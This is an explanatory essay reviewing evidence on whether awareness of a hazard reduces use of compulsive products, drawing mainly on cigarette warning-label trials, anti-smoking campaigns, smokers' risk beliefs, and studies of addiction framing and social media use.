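# Does Public Awareness of a Hazard Reduce Use of Products Engineered to Be Compulsive?

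## The question and the steps between a warning and a change in behaviour

Cigarettes, slot machines, opioids, social media feeds and AI companions (chatbots that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance) are all products that many people use more than they would like. Governments, schools and health charities often respond with warning labels, advertising campaigns, lessons and pop-up messages. They reason that people who understand a hazard will avoid it, an assumption that can be tested against evidence.

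Someone may learn that the designers of social media feeds removed the bottom of the page so that readers would have no obvious place to stop. They may disapprove of this and still spend an hour on the app in bed that evening. No survey counts people who fit that description exactly, but in a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 US adults, 53% said they spend too much time on their smartphone (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026, *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*). Of all the adults surveyed, 45% had tried to cut back in the past year, and a quarter of those who tried called themselves extremely or very successful.

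A further message is not enough for people like these, because it repeats what they already believe. Messages can still be useful, however. Another 52% of those who had tried to cut back reported being somewhat successful, and experiments show that changing people's intentions also changes their behaviour, though by less. A message that does nothing for a smoker of twenty years might also stop a teenager from starting, or persuade a voter to support a tax. The effect of a message therefore depends on what knowledge it conveys, who receives it, and which part of their use it could plausibly affect.

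### Terms and hard cases

Awareness is what people know or believe about a hazard, not what they intend to do or actually do about it. Engagement is measured use of a product, which covers whether people start, how much and how often they use it, and whether they stop. An engineered compulsive product is one whose makers design it to increase repeated use, including use that people later say they did not want.

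The last definition requires both that the maker designs the product to increase repeated use and that users regret their use, and some products meet only one of these conditions. A confectioner who adjusts the sugar and fat in a chocolate bar until buyers come back more often meets the first, and some buyers will wish they had eaten less. Chocolate is probably near the boundary, since most people's regret is mild. A good novel falls outside the definition because, although its author works hard to keep people reading past midnight, the book ends and few readers regret the hours they spent on it.

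Prescribed opioids raise the opposite difficulty, because they can be compulsive without having been engineered to be. The drug's effects on the body can make a patient dependent even if its maker formulated it only to relieve pain. If the maker then promotes higher doses and longer courses to keep patients taking the drug, the case moves much closer to the definition. Either way, opioid awareness campaigns are useful evidence because they test whether knowledge restrains use that is hard to stop.

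Software is harder to sort. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe telling addictive design features from merely engaging ones as a key challenge for policymakers. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, based on an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020 and an economic model fitted to the results. This excess use came to less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%, so the same feed can be compulsive for one user and merely engaging for another.

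Researchers disagree about whether to call heavy use of such software an addiction. Neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11, the major diagnostic manuals, recognizes social network addiction as a distinct disorder, as *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* notes. Other researchers use the term freely and measure it with questionnaires. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put its prevalence among university students at 18.4%. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who study habits, reject the label in USC Dornsife's *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*. They argue that frequent users have a strong habit that cues such as notifications set off automatically, and that believing they are addicted makes the habit harder to control.

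A commission writing in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in November 2026 used a broader term, "problematic internet use", which also covers online gambling, gaming and compulsive spending. *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the commission's estimate that more than 10% of the world's population is affected. According to *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un* (SMC España, 2026), the commission considers the evidence good enough, despite gaps, for governments to regulate features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games* (Murphy, 2026) describes a 5Rights Foundation analysis that found similar designs beyond social media, including in AI apps.

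An engineered compulsive product is defined by unwanted use rather than by a diagnosis, so the definition does not depend on settling this dispute. The dispute does matter for warning labels, because cigarettes are known to be addictive, while it is still contested whether a video feed can be.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A person can know that a product is harmful, that it is addictive, that its makers designed it to exploit its users, or that their own self-control is weak. They can easily know one of these things without knowing the others. A smoker may know that cigarettes cause lung cancer but underestimate the addiction and expect to quit without trouble next year. A gambler may know that slot machines are addictive but never have considered that engineers designed them to be. And someone may accept all of this about a product but believe that they, unlike other people, can stop whenever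 they want.

The four kinds of awareness also give people reasons to do different things. Knowing that a product is harmful is a reason to use it less. Knowing that it is addictive is mainly a reason not to start, because anyone who tries it risks being unable to stop. Knowing that its design is exploitative is a reason to distrust the maker, and perhaps to resent being manipulated, but it does not make a person better able to resist. Economists often trace weak self-control to present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards. People who recognize this weakness in themselves have a reason to restrict their later choices in advance, even if they think the product is harmless in moderation.

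Real messages tend to combine information about harm with information about addiction. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* reports that jurors in Los Angeles held Meta and YouTube liable for running apps that addict and harm young users. If readers then used the apps less, researchers could not tell from their behaviour which information had caused the change.

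### The steps a warning must pass

Psychologists have long treated persuasion as a series of stages at which a message can fail. William McGuire distinguished twelve, according to The Communication Initiative. *Message to desired action* (Therkelsen and Fiebich, 2001) reduced the series to six: reach, attention, understanding, belief, recall and action. For products that people find hard to stop using, the series also needs to include accepting that the warning applies to them and keeping up the change. The table shows how many of 1,000 people would get past each step in a six-step version, assuming that 70% of those who reach a step get past it.

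| Step | One way to fail | People remaining out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices the warning | Scrolls past it | 700 |
| Believes it | Takes it for scaremongering | 490 |
| Applies it to themselves | Thinks it is meant for heavier users | 343 |
| Forms an intention to change | Decides the product is worth the risk | 240 |
| Acts on the intention | Opens the app out of habit | 168 |
| Keeps the change up | Reinstalls the app two weeks later | 118 |

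About 12% of people complete every step, although no single step looks like much of an obstacle. These figures are illustrative, and real pass rates will vary by step and product, but they show why publicity alone has a limited effect. If the campaign reached all 1,000 people and nothing else changed, 168 would finish instead of 118. Improving the weakest step helps most, because raising a pass rate from 20% to 50% multiplies the final number by 2.5, while raising one from 70% to 100% multiplies it by about 1.4.

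The model is a simplification, because people can skip steps. For example, a smoker who never believed the warnings may quit because cigarettes have become too expensive. Someone who stops at the fourth step may have weighed the hazard and reasonably decided to carry on, in which case awareness has not failed. The warning also can't be credited with all 118 people who cut back, because some would have done so without it. Only a comparison with similar people who did not receive the warning can show how many.

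### From intention to behaviour

The best evidence on the later steps comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006). Earlier research had mostly measured people's intentions and checked later whether they had acted on them. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 such studies. But this correlation cannot show that changing an intention would change the behaviour, since people who already exercise, for example, also tend to intend to exercise.

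Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a control group, then compared the two groups' behaviour. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the group averages measured in standard deviations. Intentions rose by 0.66 and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

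This result does not apply to every warning. The meta-analysis includes only experiments in which the treatment strengthened intentions, so it begins roughly where the fourth step in the table ends and would exclude a warning that nobody believes. Some treatments may also have changed behaviour in another way, such as by teaching a skill, in which case 0.36 overstates the effect of intention alone. The ratio is also not constant. McDermott (2016) notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with this one.

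The 47 experiments also cover many kinds of behaviour, and the use of products engineered to be compulsive is probably among the harder ones to change. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour, because a familiar time or place can trigger a habit before any intention takes effect. They attribute most of the gap between intention and behaviour to "inclined abstainers", people who mean to change but do not. Some forget, or have second thoughts at the decisive moment because they did not foresee how strong the urge would be. Others start well but then avoid checking their progress because they might not like what they find.

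Many people fail to act on their intentions even where nobody profits from their failure. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 46% of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. It also argues that researchers measure this gap badly. Studies often ask about a vague intention covering months and compare it with behaviour in a single week, which makes the link between the two look weaker than it is. Intentions also fluctuate. In one study the paper discusses, about half of the variation in people's intentions to exercise came from changes within the same person over time. This seems especially relevant to phones, because someone who sincerely resolves at breakfast to use their phone less may no longer intend to by midnight.

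### What to count as success

A warning can affect one stage of use, such as starting, without affecting the others. Someone who has never used a product has no habit to override and may face the decision to start only occasionally. A daily user decides whether to continue many times a day, mostly without deliberating, so a resolution to stop has to hold each time. Sheeran and Webb found that as people gain experience with a behaviour, their intentions become more stable and at first predict it better, but beyond a certain point predict it less well as the behaviour becomes automatic. A warning that works on beginners may therefore fail with heavy users who understood it equally well.

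Quitting a drug can cause withdrawal, and quitting a social product means losing contact with everyone who stays. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) reports that students wanted $59 to quit TikTok but would have paid $28 to have it shut down for everyone. People in that position stay because others do, not because they lack information about the app, and warning each of them separately does not change that.

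Averages can also hide opposite responses. Anderson and Wood analysed posts by more than 9,000 Facebook users from before and after a redesign that the company intended to increase posting. Occasional users posted more, but users with strong habits immediately posted less, apparently because the redesign had disturbed the cues they were used to.

Many studies of warnings measure perceived message effectiveness rather than use. Perceived message effectiveness is people's own rating of how much a message would discourage them. On one standard scale, which *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* reproduces, smokers rate how far they agree with three statements, including "This message makes smoking seem unpleasant to me". Such ratings are easy to collect and capture a reaction. In *Perceptions of plain packaging and health warning labels for cannabis*, young adults rated a warning about addiction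 the least effective of five and one about brain development the most effective, but these ratings do not show that either warning would lead anyone to use less cannabis.

These ratings can predict who will change without identifying which message helps. Defenders point out that people who rate messages highly are more likely to change later, but a smoker who already wants to quit may give every message a high score and then quit, whichever message they saw. Changes in attitude or intention, measured against a comparison group, are better evidence. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether the outcome is attitude, intention or behaviour. Researchers can therefore reasonably use intentions to choose between two warnings, but not to estimate how much the better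 one will reduce use.

Asking people how much they use a product is a weak substitute for recording it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that compared people's reports of their media use with logs from their devices or networks. The correlation was 0.38. The average report fell within 5% of the average log in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Over-reporting and under-reporting were equally common, so no simple correction will fix the errors. Questionnaires on problematic use had an even weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25. In a trial of a warning, the message may also change what people report without changing what they do.

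In *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy*, Zimmermann describes students at IE University who turned on screen-time tracking and submitted screenshots of the results. They became better at estimating their own use, and many said that tracking gave them a sense of control, but the screenshots showed no reduction in overall screen time. Researchers who relied on the students' impressions would probably have counted the tracking as a success. The result may not generalize, because the students were taking part in a workshop on attention at one university.

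Logs record how long people use a product, but not whether they enjoyed or regretted that time. A fall in logged use therefore shows that a warning changed behaviour, but not that it removed the use people did not want. Researchers still have to ask people which use they regret.

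## Knowing that a product is harmful: the evidence from smoking

The strongest evidence that awareness can reduce the use of an addictive product comes from the United States in the 1960s. In 1963 American adults smoked an average of about 4,345 cigarettes, the highest figure on record. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, released a report by ten scientists who had reviewed more than 7,000 articles. They concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

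Not all of this shift can be attributed to the report, because newspapers had covered the link with cancer since the early 1950s. Smoking changed much less than belief did. Consumption fell by about 3.5% in 1964, to 4,194 cigarettes per adult, but rose in each of the next two years, reversing about 60% of the drop by 1966.

The anti-smoking broadcasts that followed seem to have done more. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that its fairness doctrine, which required stations to air both sides of controversial issues, applied to cigarette advertising. Stations had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and they ran roughly one for every three cigarette commercials. Annual consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970, to 3,985 cigarettes. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. The ban also ended stations' obligation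 to air the anti-smoking messages, and most of them disappeared. By 1973 consumption had risen to 4,148.

Smoking fell while the broadcasts ran and rose after they stopped, which suggests that they reduced smoking. But the whole country heard them at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and states were also raising cigarette taxes. The economists Lewit, Coate and Grossman estimated in 1981 that the share of teenagers who smoked was 3 percentage points lower during the broadcasts than in the 16 months before them, which suggests that part of the effect came from fewer people starting to smoke. The economist Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that without the publicity since 1964 and the policies that accompanied it, consumption in 1975 would have been 20% to 30% higher. His estimate depends on how much smoking would otherwise have grown, which nobody could observe.

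### Who responded

The response differed greatly by education. In 1966 about 34% of American college graduates smoked, as did about 37% of adults who had not finished high school. By 1987 the rate had fallen to 16% among graduates but only to 36% among adults without a high school diploma, according to figures in the Surgeon General's 1989 report. The gap between the two groups grew from 3 percentage points to about 20.

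In the 1980s, about nine in ten adults accepted that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, yet the gap in smoking between graduates and people with less schooling was still widening. Ignorance therefore cannot explain most of the gap, although graduates may have heard about the risk earlier and trusted the warnings more. The gap probably arose in the steps between believing a warning and quitting for good. Smokers with less schooling may have had less help with quitting and more friends who smoked.

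### Pictures on packs

People in today's trials of cigarette warnings already know that smoking is harmful. The trials can therefore show whether a more vivid reminder changes behaviour, but not what happens when smokers first learn of the harm, as many did in the 1960s.

Printing such a reminder on the pack costs little. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day could see the warning 7,300 times a year. They combined 37 experiments comparing picture warnings with text warnings, with 33,613 participants in total. Pictures did better on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention, emotional reactions, and intentions to quit or not to start. But they noted that researchers had rarely measured smoking itself.

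For *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina and asked them to bring in about a week's supply of cigarettes at each visit for four weeks. Staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers got an existing text warning on the side of the pack, and the other half got a picture and a new text warning covering the top half of the front and back.

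During the four weeks, 40% of the picture group tried to quit (stopped for at least a day because they wanted to give up), compared with 34% of the text group. That is one extra attempt for every 17 smokers. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group, or one extra person for every 53. The evidence for the second result is weak, because the data are compatible with a difference as small as 0.1 percentage points or as large as 3.7.

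The picture group did not rate smoking as more dangerous than the other group did. Both put their likelihood of harm at 3.4 on a five-point scale. But the picture group felt more fear, thought more about the harms, and talked more about the warnings and about quitting. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, a later analysis of the same trial found that the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable. The labels therefore changed behaviour without raising awareness, which makes the trial stronger evidence for vivid reminders than for information.

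The trial also has limitations that probably make the pictures look more effective than they are. Participants reported their own quitting and knew that the study concerned pack labels, and smokers interested in giving up may have been more likely to volunteer. The picture labels were larger and more prominent than the text ones, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the images. Taking part may itself have prompted some attempts to quit in both groups. About 26% of the text group had tried to quit in the month before the trial and 34% did so during it, although American packs had carried the same warnings for decades.

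### A trial with smokers who were not ready to quit

Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, tested picture warnings on daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. Participants bought their cigarettes through a study website. After a month with their usual packs, 357 people received one of three kinds of pack for three months: their usual US brand, a blank olive pack with no branding, or an olive pack with an Australian warning that showed gangrene, a sick newborn or throat cancer.

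Smokers who received the graphic packs enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought about quitting more often than smokers with their usual packs. Their concern about health also rose somewhat more, although the paper reports this difference as statistically significant in its results and not significant in its discussion. Removing the branding had no such effect, so the pictures caused the change.

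The graphic packs did not reduce smoking more than the other packs did. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7% of the usual-pack group and 3.5% of the blank-pack group. Consumption fell by about two cigarettes a day in all three groups. Saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference between the groups.

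| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 2,149 smokers, a fifth of them non-daily | 357 daily smokers not ready to quit |
| Time with the labels | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Comparison | Text warning on the side of the pack | Usual US pack |
| Quit at the end | 5.7% against 3.8%, for 7 days | 5.5% against 4.7%, for 30 days |
| Odds ratio for quitting (95% interval) | 1.53 (1.02 to 2.29) | 1.1 (0.32 to 3.79) |

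An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the pictures made no difference to quitting, and higher values favour the pictures.

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) reports a one-year follow-up of the San Diego participants. At 12 months, 78% of the graphic group and 76% of the usual-pack group smoked daily, and both groups averaged about nine cigarettes a day. Everyone had been back on ordinary packs for about eight months by then, so this result measures the lasting effect of three months of graphic packs, not the effect of using them for a year.

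The follow-up also shows why a comparison group matters. Nearly everyone in the graphic group smoked daily at the start. Daily smoking later fell by about 19 percentage points in that group and by 22 points among people who kept their usual packs. A researcher who had studied only the graphic group might have credited the labels with the decline.

The labels did lead more smokers to hide their packs. The share of the graphic group who did so at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57%, then returned to its earlier level within a month of the packs' removal. Pierce and colleagues think that smokers were responding to other people's disgust. The hiding built up over several weeks, and about three in ten of those who answered a later questionnaire described family, friends or others nearby recoiling from the pack. Some smokers may also have hidden their packs to avoid looking at the picture.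 Hidden packs also stop advertising the brand to other people, an effect that a study of the smoker's own consumption would not measure.

### How both trials can be right

The two trials' estimates for quitting are compatible. They look contradictory mainly because only one trial produced a significant result. The San Diego trial's interval runs from a large reduction in the odds of quitting to an almost fourfold increase, and easily includes the increase that Brewer and colleagues reported.

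The San Diego trial was far too small to reliably detect a rise in quitting from 3.8% to 5.7%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 2,000 smokers in each group. Strong and colleagues had about 120 in each, which gave them a chance of about one in ten. The difference between the 4.7% and 5.5% in their trial amounts to roughly one person. Even the larger trial had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a rise from 3.8% to 5.7%, and statistically significant results from trials with modest power tend to overstate the true effect.

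The participants also differed. More than a quarter of those in the larger trial had tried to quit in the previous month, and a picture may be enough to prompt another attempt by someone already close to making one. The San Diego trial enrolled only people with no current plan to quit. Getting them to think more about quitting was only an early step toward getting them to quit.

The outcomes also differ in difficulty, since stopping for a day is much easier than stopping for a month. Even in the trial that favoured pictures, most attempts to stop had failed by the end. Timing may matter too, because a shocking image could have less effect by the twelfth week than it had in the fourth.

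Two features of the San Diego trial probably hid part of any effect. Participants still bought about half of their cigarettes in ordinary packs from shops. The researchers also texted all three groups every day about their smoking, and every week about health and quitting. Thoughts of quitting rose even among participants with their usual packs, perhaps because the texts also acted as a warning.

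Strong and colleagues' conclusion that graphic labels did not affect smoking therefore goes further than the evidence on quitting allows. It is better supported for the number of cigarettes smoked, because the results make an average reduction of more than about two a day unlikely. The most plausible reading of both trials is that pictures prompt some extra attempts to quit, few of those attempts last, and people who keep smoking smoke about as much as before.

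Neither trial could test whether warnings keep people from starting to smoke, because all the participants already smoked. This is a serious omission, since warnings might work better on people who have not started. The experiments that Noar and colleagues combined suggest that pictures strengthen intentions not to start. However, Noar and colleagues also mention a study in which pictures did not raise young people's expectations of being non-smokers a year later. To measure the effect on starting, researchers would have to follow thousands of teenagers for years, with different packs in circulation around each group.

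### Labels across whole countries

National studies can in principle measure effects on both starting and quitting, because a new label reaches everyone. By 2021, more than 120 countries required graphic warnings. Strong and colleagues cite two analyses with conflicting results. One found that smoking fell in Canada after the country introduced picture labels, while the other found no link between such labels and smoking across 60 countries. Brewer and colleagues report that most large before-and-after studies found more quit attempts and less smoking, but they give these studies limited weight. Governments often introduce labels together with higher taxes or smoking bans, and smoking was already falling in many countries.

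The national evidence is clearer about what people learn. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time and found that graphic labels raised both perceived harm and intentions to quit. People learn most from labels when the fact is new to them. After Australia put a warning about blindness on packs, more smokers knew that smoking can cause it. Canadian smokers learned about bladder cancer from a new label, and when Canada dropped its warnings about impotence and carbon monoxide, awareness of those facts declined.

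The design of a warning also seems to matter. When Malaysia moved from text to pictures, five of six measures of smokers' reactions improved, including how often they thought about quitting. When China introduced new text-only warnings, two of the six improved. But in India, replacing a symbolic scorpion on smokeless tobacco with pictures of disease did not significantly improve any measure. Some smokers also resist warnings. In a German experiment with 60 people, smokers rated their own risk lower after seeing warning labels. An American analysis in the same review found that pictures increased reactance, or resistance to a message that people feel threatens their freedom, but that intentions to quit still rose.

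Pang and colleagues also found that labels of every format became less effective over time. Picture warnings in Canada lost their effect faster than text warnings in the United States, but they remained more effective throughout the study. Results from Australia, Canada and Britain suggest that large warnings stay effective longer than small ones, while alternating between two sets of warnings did not seem to help. A short trial of a new label may therefore overstate how effective it will be in its fifth year.

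Learning about the risks of smoking from a label may have little to do with quitting. In *How the New European Union's (Pictorial) Tobacco Health Warnings Influence Quit Attempts*, van Mourik, Candel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,017 Dutch smokers in 2016, soon after picture labels were introduced, and again a year later. The more smokers noticed the warnings, the more they knew about the risks, but that knowledge did not predict whether they tried to quit. Smokers who worried more about their health had a stronger intention to quit, which in turn predicted quit attempts. Smokers who felt that people around them wanted them to stop were also more likely to try.

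This fits the American pack trial, in which fear and conversation rose while beliefs about harm stayed the same. But the Dutch study is weaker evidence because it had no comparison group and measured noticing and worry in the same survey. Smokers who were already worried may have paid more attention to their packs.

### Campaigns that ask adults to quit

A television advertisement has more time than a warning label to tell a story and give viewers a number to call. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched *Tips From Former Smokers*, the first federally funded national anti-smoking campaign. In its advertisements, people described living with diseases that smoking had caused. Most viewers probably already knew that smoking causes disease, but many had probably never seen the daily routines the advertisements showed, such as cleaning a hole in the throat before getting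 dressed.

The first run lasted three months and cost $54 million. Brewer and colleagues cite an evaluation that estimated a 3.7 percentage point increase in quit attempts, equivalent to 1.64 million extra attempts and 220,000 people who were not smoking at follow-up. On those figures, about 13% of the extra attempts were succeeding at follow-up, at a cost of roughly $245 per person who had stopped. Some of them will have relapsed later, so the cost per person who quit for good was higher.

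The evaluators surveyed smokers before and after the advertisements but had no comparable group who had not been exposed, so some of the increase may have happened anyway. The estimate is also not directly comparable to the 6-point increase in the pack trial, because it covers smokers across the country, including those who missed the advertisements, while the trial covered paid volunteers who handled packs with the warning every day. If the estimate is roughly right, the campaign shows that a small change in a very large population can be worth the money.

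Advice on how to quit may add to the effect of information about harm. Brewer and colleagues left a quitting service's phone number off their labels because of earlier lawsuits. They suspect that including it would have increased the labels' effect, because fear fades quickly unless people can act on it. *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* describes a two-week trial in which 356 smokers received small text warnings, large picture warnings, leaflets inside the pack about the benefits of quitting and how to do it, or both pictures and leaflets. Smokers given only leaflets noticed and read the messages more often than those given text warnings. The trial did not measure quitting, so whether the advice helped anyone stop is unknown.

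### The American rule in 2026

The United States was the first country to require warnings on cigarette packs, in 1966, but its packs still have no pictures. In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require graphic warnings, and in 2011 the agency issued a rule with the stated aim of reducing smoking. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2012, saying the FDA had "not provided a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. The larger pack trial began in 2014.

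When the FDA tried again in 2020, it changed the goal. According to *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, the agency said the new rule was meant to improve public understanding of the harms, not to reduce smoking. That goal is easier to meet, because labels can achieve it by teaching people unfamiliar facts, even if smoking does not decline at all.

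The new goal has not saved the rule so far. In 2025 a court in Georgia cancelled it because the FDA had not released the raw data from its studies for public comment. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit* reports that tobacco companies obtained the data through the lawsuit and produced an analysis in which the new warnings did no better than an existing one about carbon monoxide. The FDA has appealed. On August 18, 2026, in the separate Texas case that Willett decided, the appeals court upheld a postponement of the rule because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA wanted eleven. Neither court ruled that graphic warnings fail to reduce smoking. American packs still carry the text warnings, in use since 1985, that Brewer and colleagues gave their control group.

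## Knowing that a product is addictive

Someone can believe that cigarettes cause cancer and still feel safe because they expect to quit long before they get sick. A warning about addiction gives them a reason to doubt that they will quit in time.

### The dispute over what smokers know

In the early 1990s the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that smokers know the risks of smoking and even exaggerate them. He relied on a national telephone survey that asked more than 3,000 people aged 16 and over how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. Their answers were far too high, and those aged 16 to 21 overestimated the risk by even more than older people did. People who thought the risk was greater were also less likely to smoke. Viscusi concluded that young people make an informed trade-off when they take up smoking, and that campaigns to raise their awareness further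 make little sense. Cigarette companies have used much the same argument to defend themselves against lawsuits from sick smokers.

In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1998) raised four objections to Viscusi's argument. People may know the odds of getting lung cancer without any idea of what it is like to have it. Viscusi asked people about a group of 100 other smokers, and people tend to think their own risk is lower. Someone who smokes a pack a day for 40 years smokes about 300,000 cigarettes, and because the harm builds up over all of them, a smoker may see no danger in the next one. And young people underestimate how hard it will be to stop.

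According to Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), Viscusi accounted for addiction by treating the unpleasantness of quitting as one of the "costs of change" that come with many choices, such as getting married. But people make an informed choice only if they foresee those costs. Viscusi himself asked whether a 20-year-old smoker fully recognizes how much they will value their health when they are older.

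Slovic also surveyed students at a high school in a small Oregon town. Nearly all of them, smokers included, agreed that smoking a pack a day will eventually harm a person's health. But of the 50 who smoked at least six cigarettes a day, about a third said smoking carries no risk at all in the first few years. The sample was small, but the answers show how a teenager can believe that smoking is harmful and still see no reason to stop this year.

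Later research gives each side some support. The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) reports that more than half of current smokers thought their own risk of lung cancer was at most twice that of a non-smoker, when smoking multiplies the risk many times over. This is compatible with Viscusi's survey, because people who overestimate how many smokers get lung cancer may also overestimate how many non-smokers do, and so underestimate how much smoking adds to the risk. On the other side, *Are mature smokers misinformed?* compared the beliefs of people aged 50 to 70 with estimates based on a large health survey and found that people in this group were not overly optimistic. Most smokers that age, however, started decades earlier.

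People who greatly overestimate the cancer risk of smoking can still underestimate their own risk if they are too confident of quitting. As an illustration, suppose that 15 of every 100 lifelong smokers get lung cancer, and that a teenager who starts smoking has a 70% chance of smoking for life. Leaving out the smaller risk to people who quit, the teenager's risk is about 10.5%. If the teenager believes that 40 of every 100 lifelong smokers get lung cancer, but sees only a 10% chance of smoking for life, they will put their own risk at 4%, less than half of what it is.

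### What smokers expect and what they do

The best-known evidence on young smokers' expectations comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan study of American high school seniors. Among seniors who smoked at least a pack a day, 32% expected that they probably or definitely would not be smoking in five years. Five to six years later, only 13% of the pack-a-day group had quit, and 72% still smoked at least a pack a day. Among seniors who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 32% had quit by the follow-up, but 48% were smoking more.

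These figures show that smokers as a group were too optimistic about quitting, although about two-thirds of the heavy smokers did not expect to have quit. The figures don't show why people carried on, and some may have changed their minds about wanting to stop. But regret seems to have been common. When Slovic asked 58 University of Oregon students who smoked daily whether they would start again if they could go back, 55% said no and 36% said yes. Among those who had smoked for at least five years, 65% said no.

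*Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation* (2018) gives stronger evidence, because the 397 smokers in its experiment had a financial reason to predict honestly whether they would abstain. Researchers offered them payments of varying size over 12 weeks for not smoking, checked their claims with saliva tests, and compared the results with their predictions. The smokers overestimated how likely they were to abstain by nearly 100%, whatever the payment. The predictions covered weeks rather than years, so a slow change in tastes is unlikely to explain the gap. Economists expect this pattern from people who do not foresee their own present bias.

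Teenagers who smoke are more confident that they could quit than teenagers who don't smoke. Scientific American's *Dangerous Optimism* describes a survey in which 60% of smokers aged 12 to 17 agreed that they could smoke for a few years and then quit if they wanted to, compared with 48% of adult smokers and 26% of teenage non-smokers. Confident teenagers may be more likely to start smoking, or teenagers who smoke may become confident because the belief is comforting. Correcting the belief early would keep teenagers from starting only if the first explanation is right.

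### Why a warning about addiction should help

The case for addiction warnings depends on people learning that a product is addictive, accepting that they could become addicted themselves, and therefore avoiding it or limiting their use.

For cigarettes, many non-smokers already accept the first two. In *Non-Smoking Male Adolescents' Reactions to Cigarette Warnings*, 32% of boys rated their chance of becoming addicted if they smoked at least once a week as high, and another 35% rated it as almost certain. Their ratings did not depend on whether they had seen warnings about addiction or about lung cancer. These boys would learn little from another message saying that cigarettes are addictive. It might instead inform teenagers who have begun to experiment, but they may be the least willing to apply it to themselves.

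People who have not started using a product can more easily act on the belief that it is addictive. A daily user who learns the same fact might decide to get help, or might decide that trying to stop is pointless. None of these studies tested whether better forecasts keep teenagers from smoking. People also do not seem to find addiction warnings persuasive, since young adults in the cannabis study gave one a low rating.

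### Why the word "addictive" might backfire

An opposing account is that addiction warnings can increase use by lowering perceived control, a person's belief that they can regulate their own use. On this account, people who believe a warning conclude that their use is partly beyond their control, expect any attempt at restraint to fail, and stop trying.

Meng (2017) tested the idea in a doctoral dissertation at Boston University, *How addictive frames can undermine perceived control*. In one study, students read either an article saying that chocolate is addictive or an unrelated article, then received a cup of either M&Ms, which contain chocolate, or Skittles, which do not, supposedly for a taste test. Meng weighed the cups afterwards. Students who had read that chocolate is addictive ate an average of 28.5 g of M&Ms, compared with 12.9 g in the other group. The article did not significantly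 change how many Skittles students ate, so it does not seem to have weakened their restraint in general.

The table compares this result with others from the dissertation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect.

| What Meng measured | People | Told it was addictive | Comparison group | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M&Ms eaten | 79 | 28.5 g | 12.9 g | < .001 |
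| M&Ms eaten, another study | 164 | 21.7 g | 12.7 g | < .01 |
| Granola eaten | 152 | 10.7 g | 7.3 g | .04 |
| Peas eaten | 155 | 5.1 g | 4.4 g | .60 |
| Pornographic images viewed | 230 | 67 | 58 | .08 |
| Social media use in one week | 41 | 3.27 hours | 2.32 hours | .43 |

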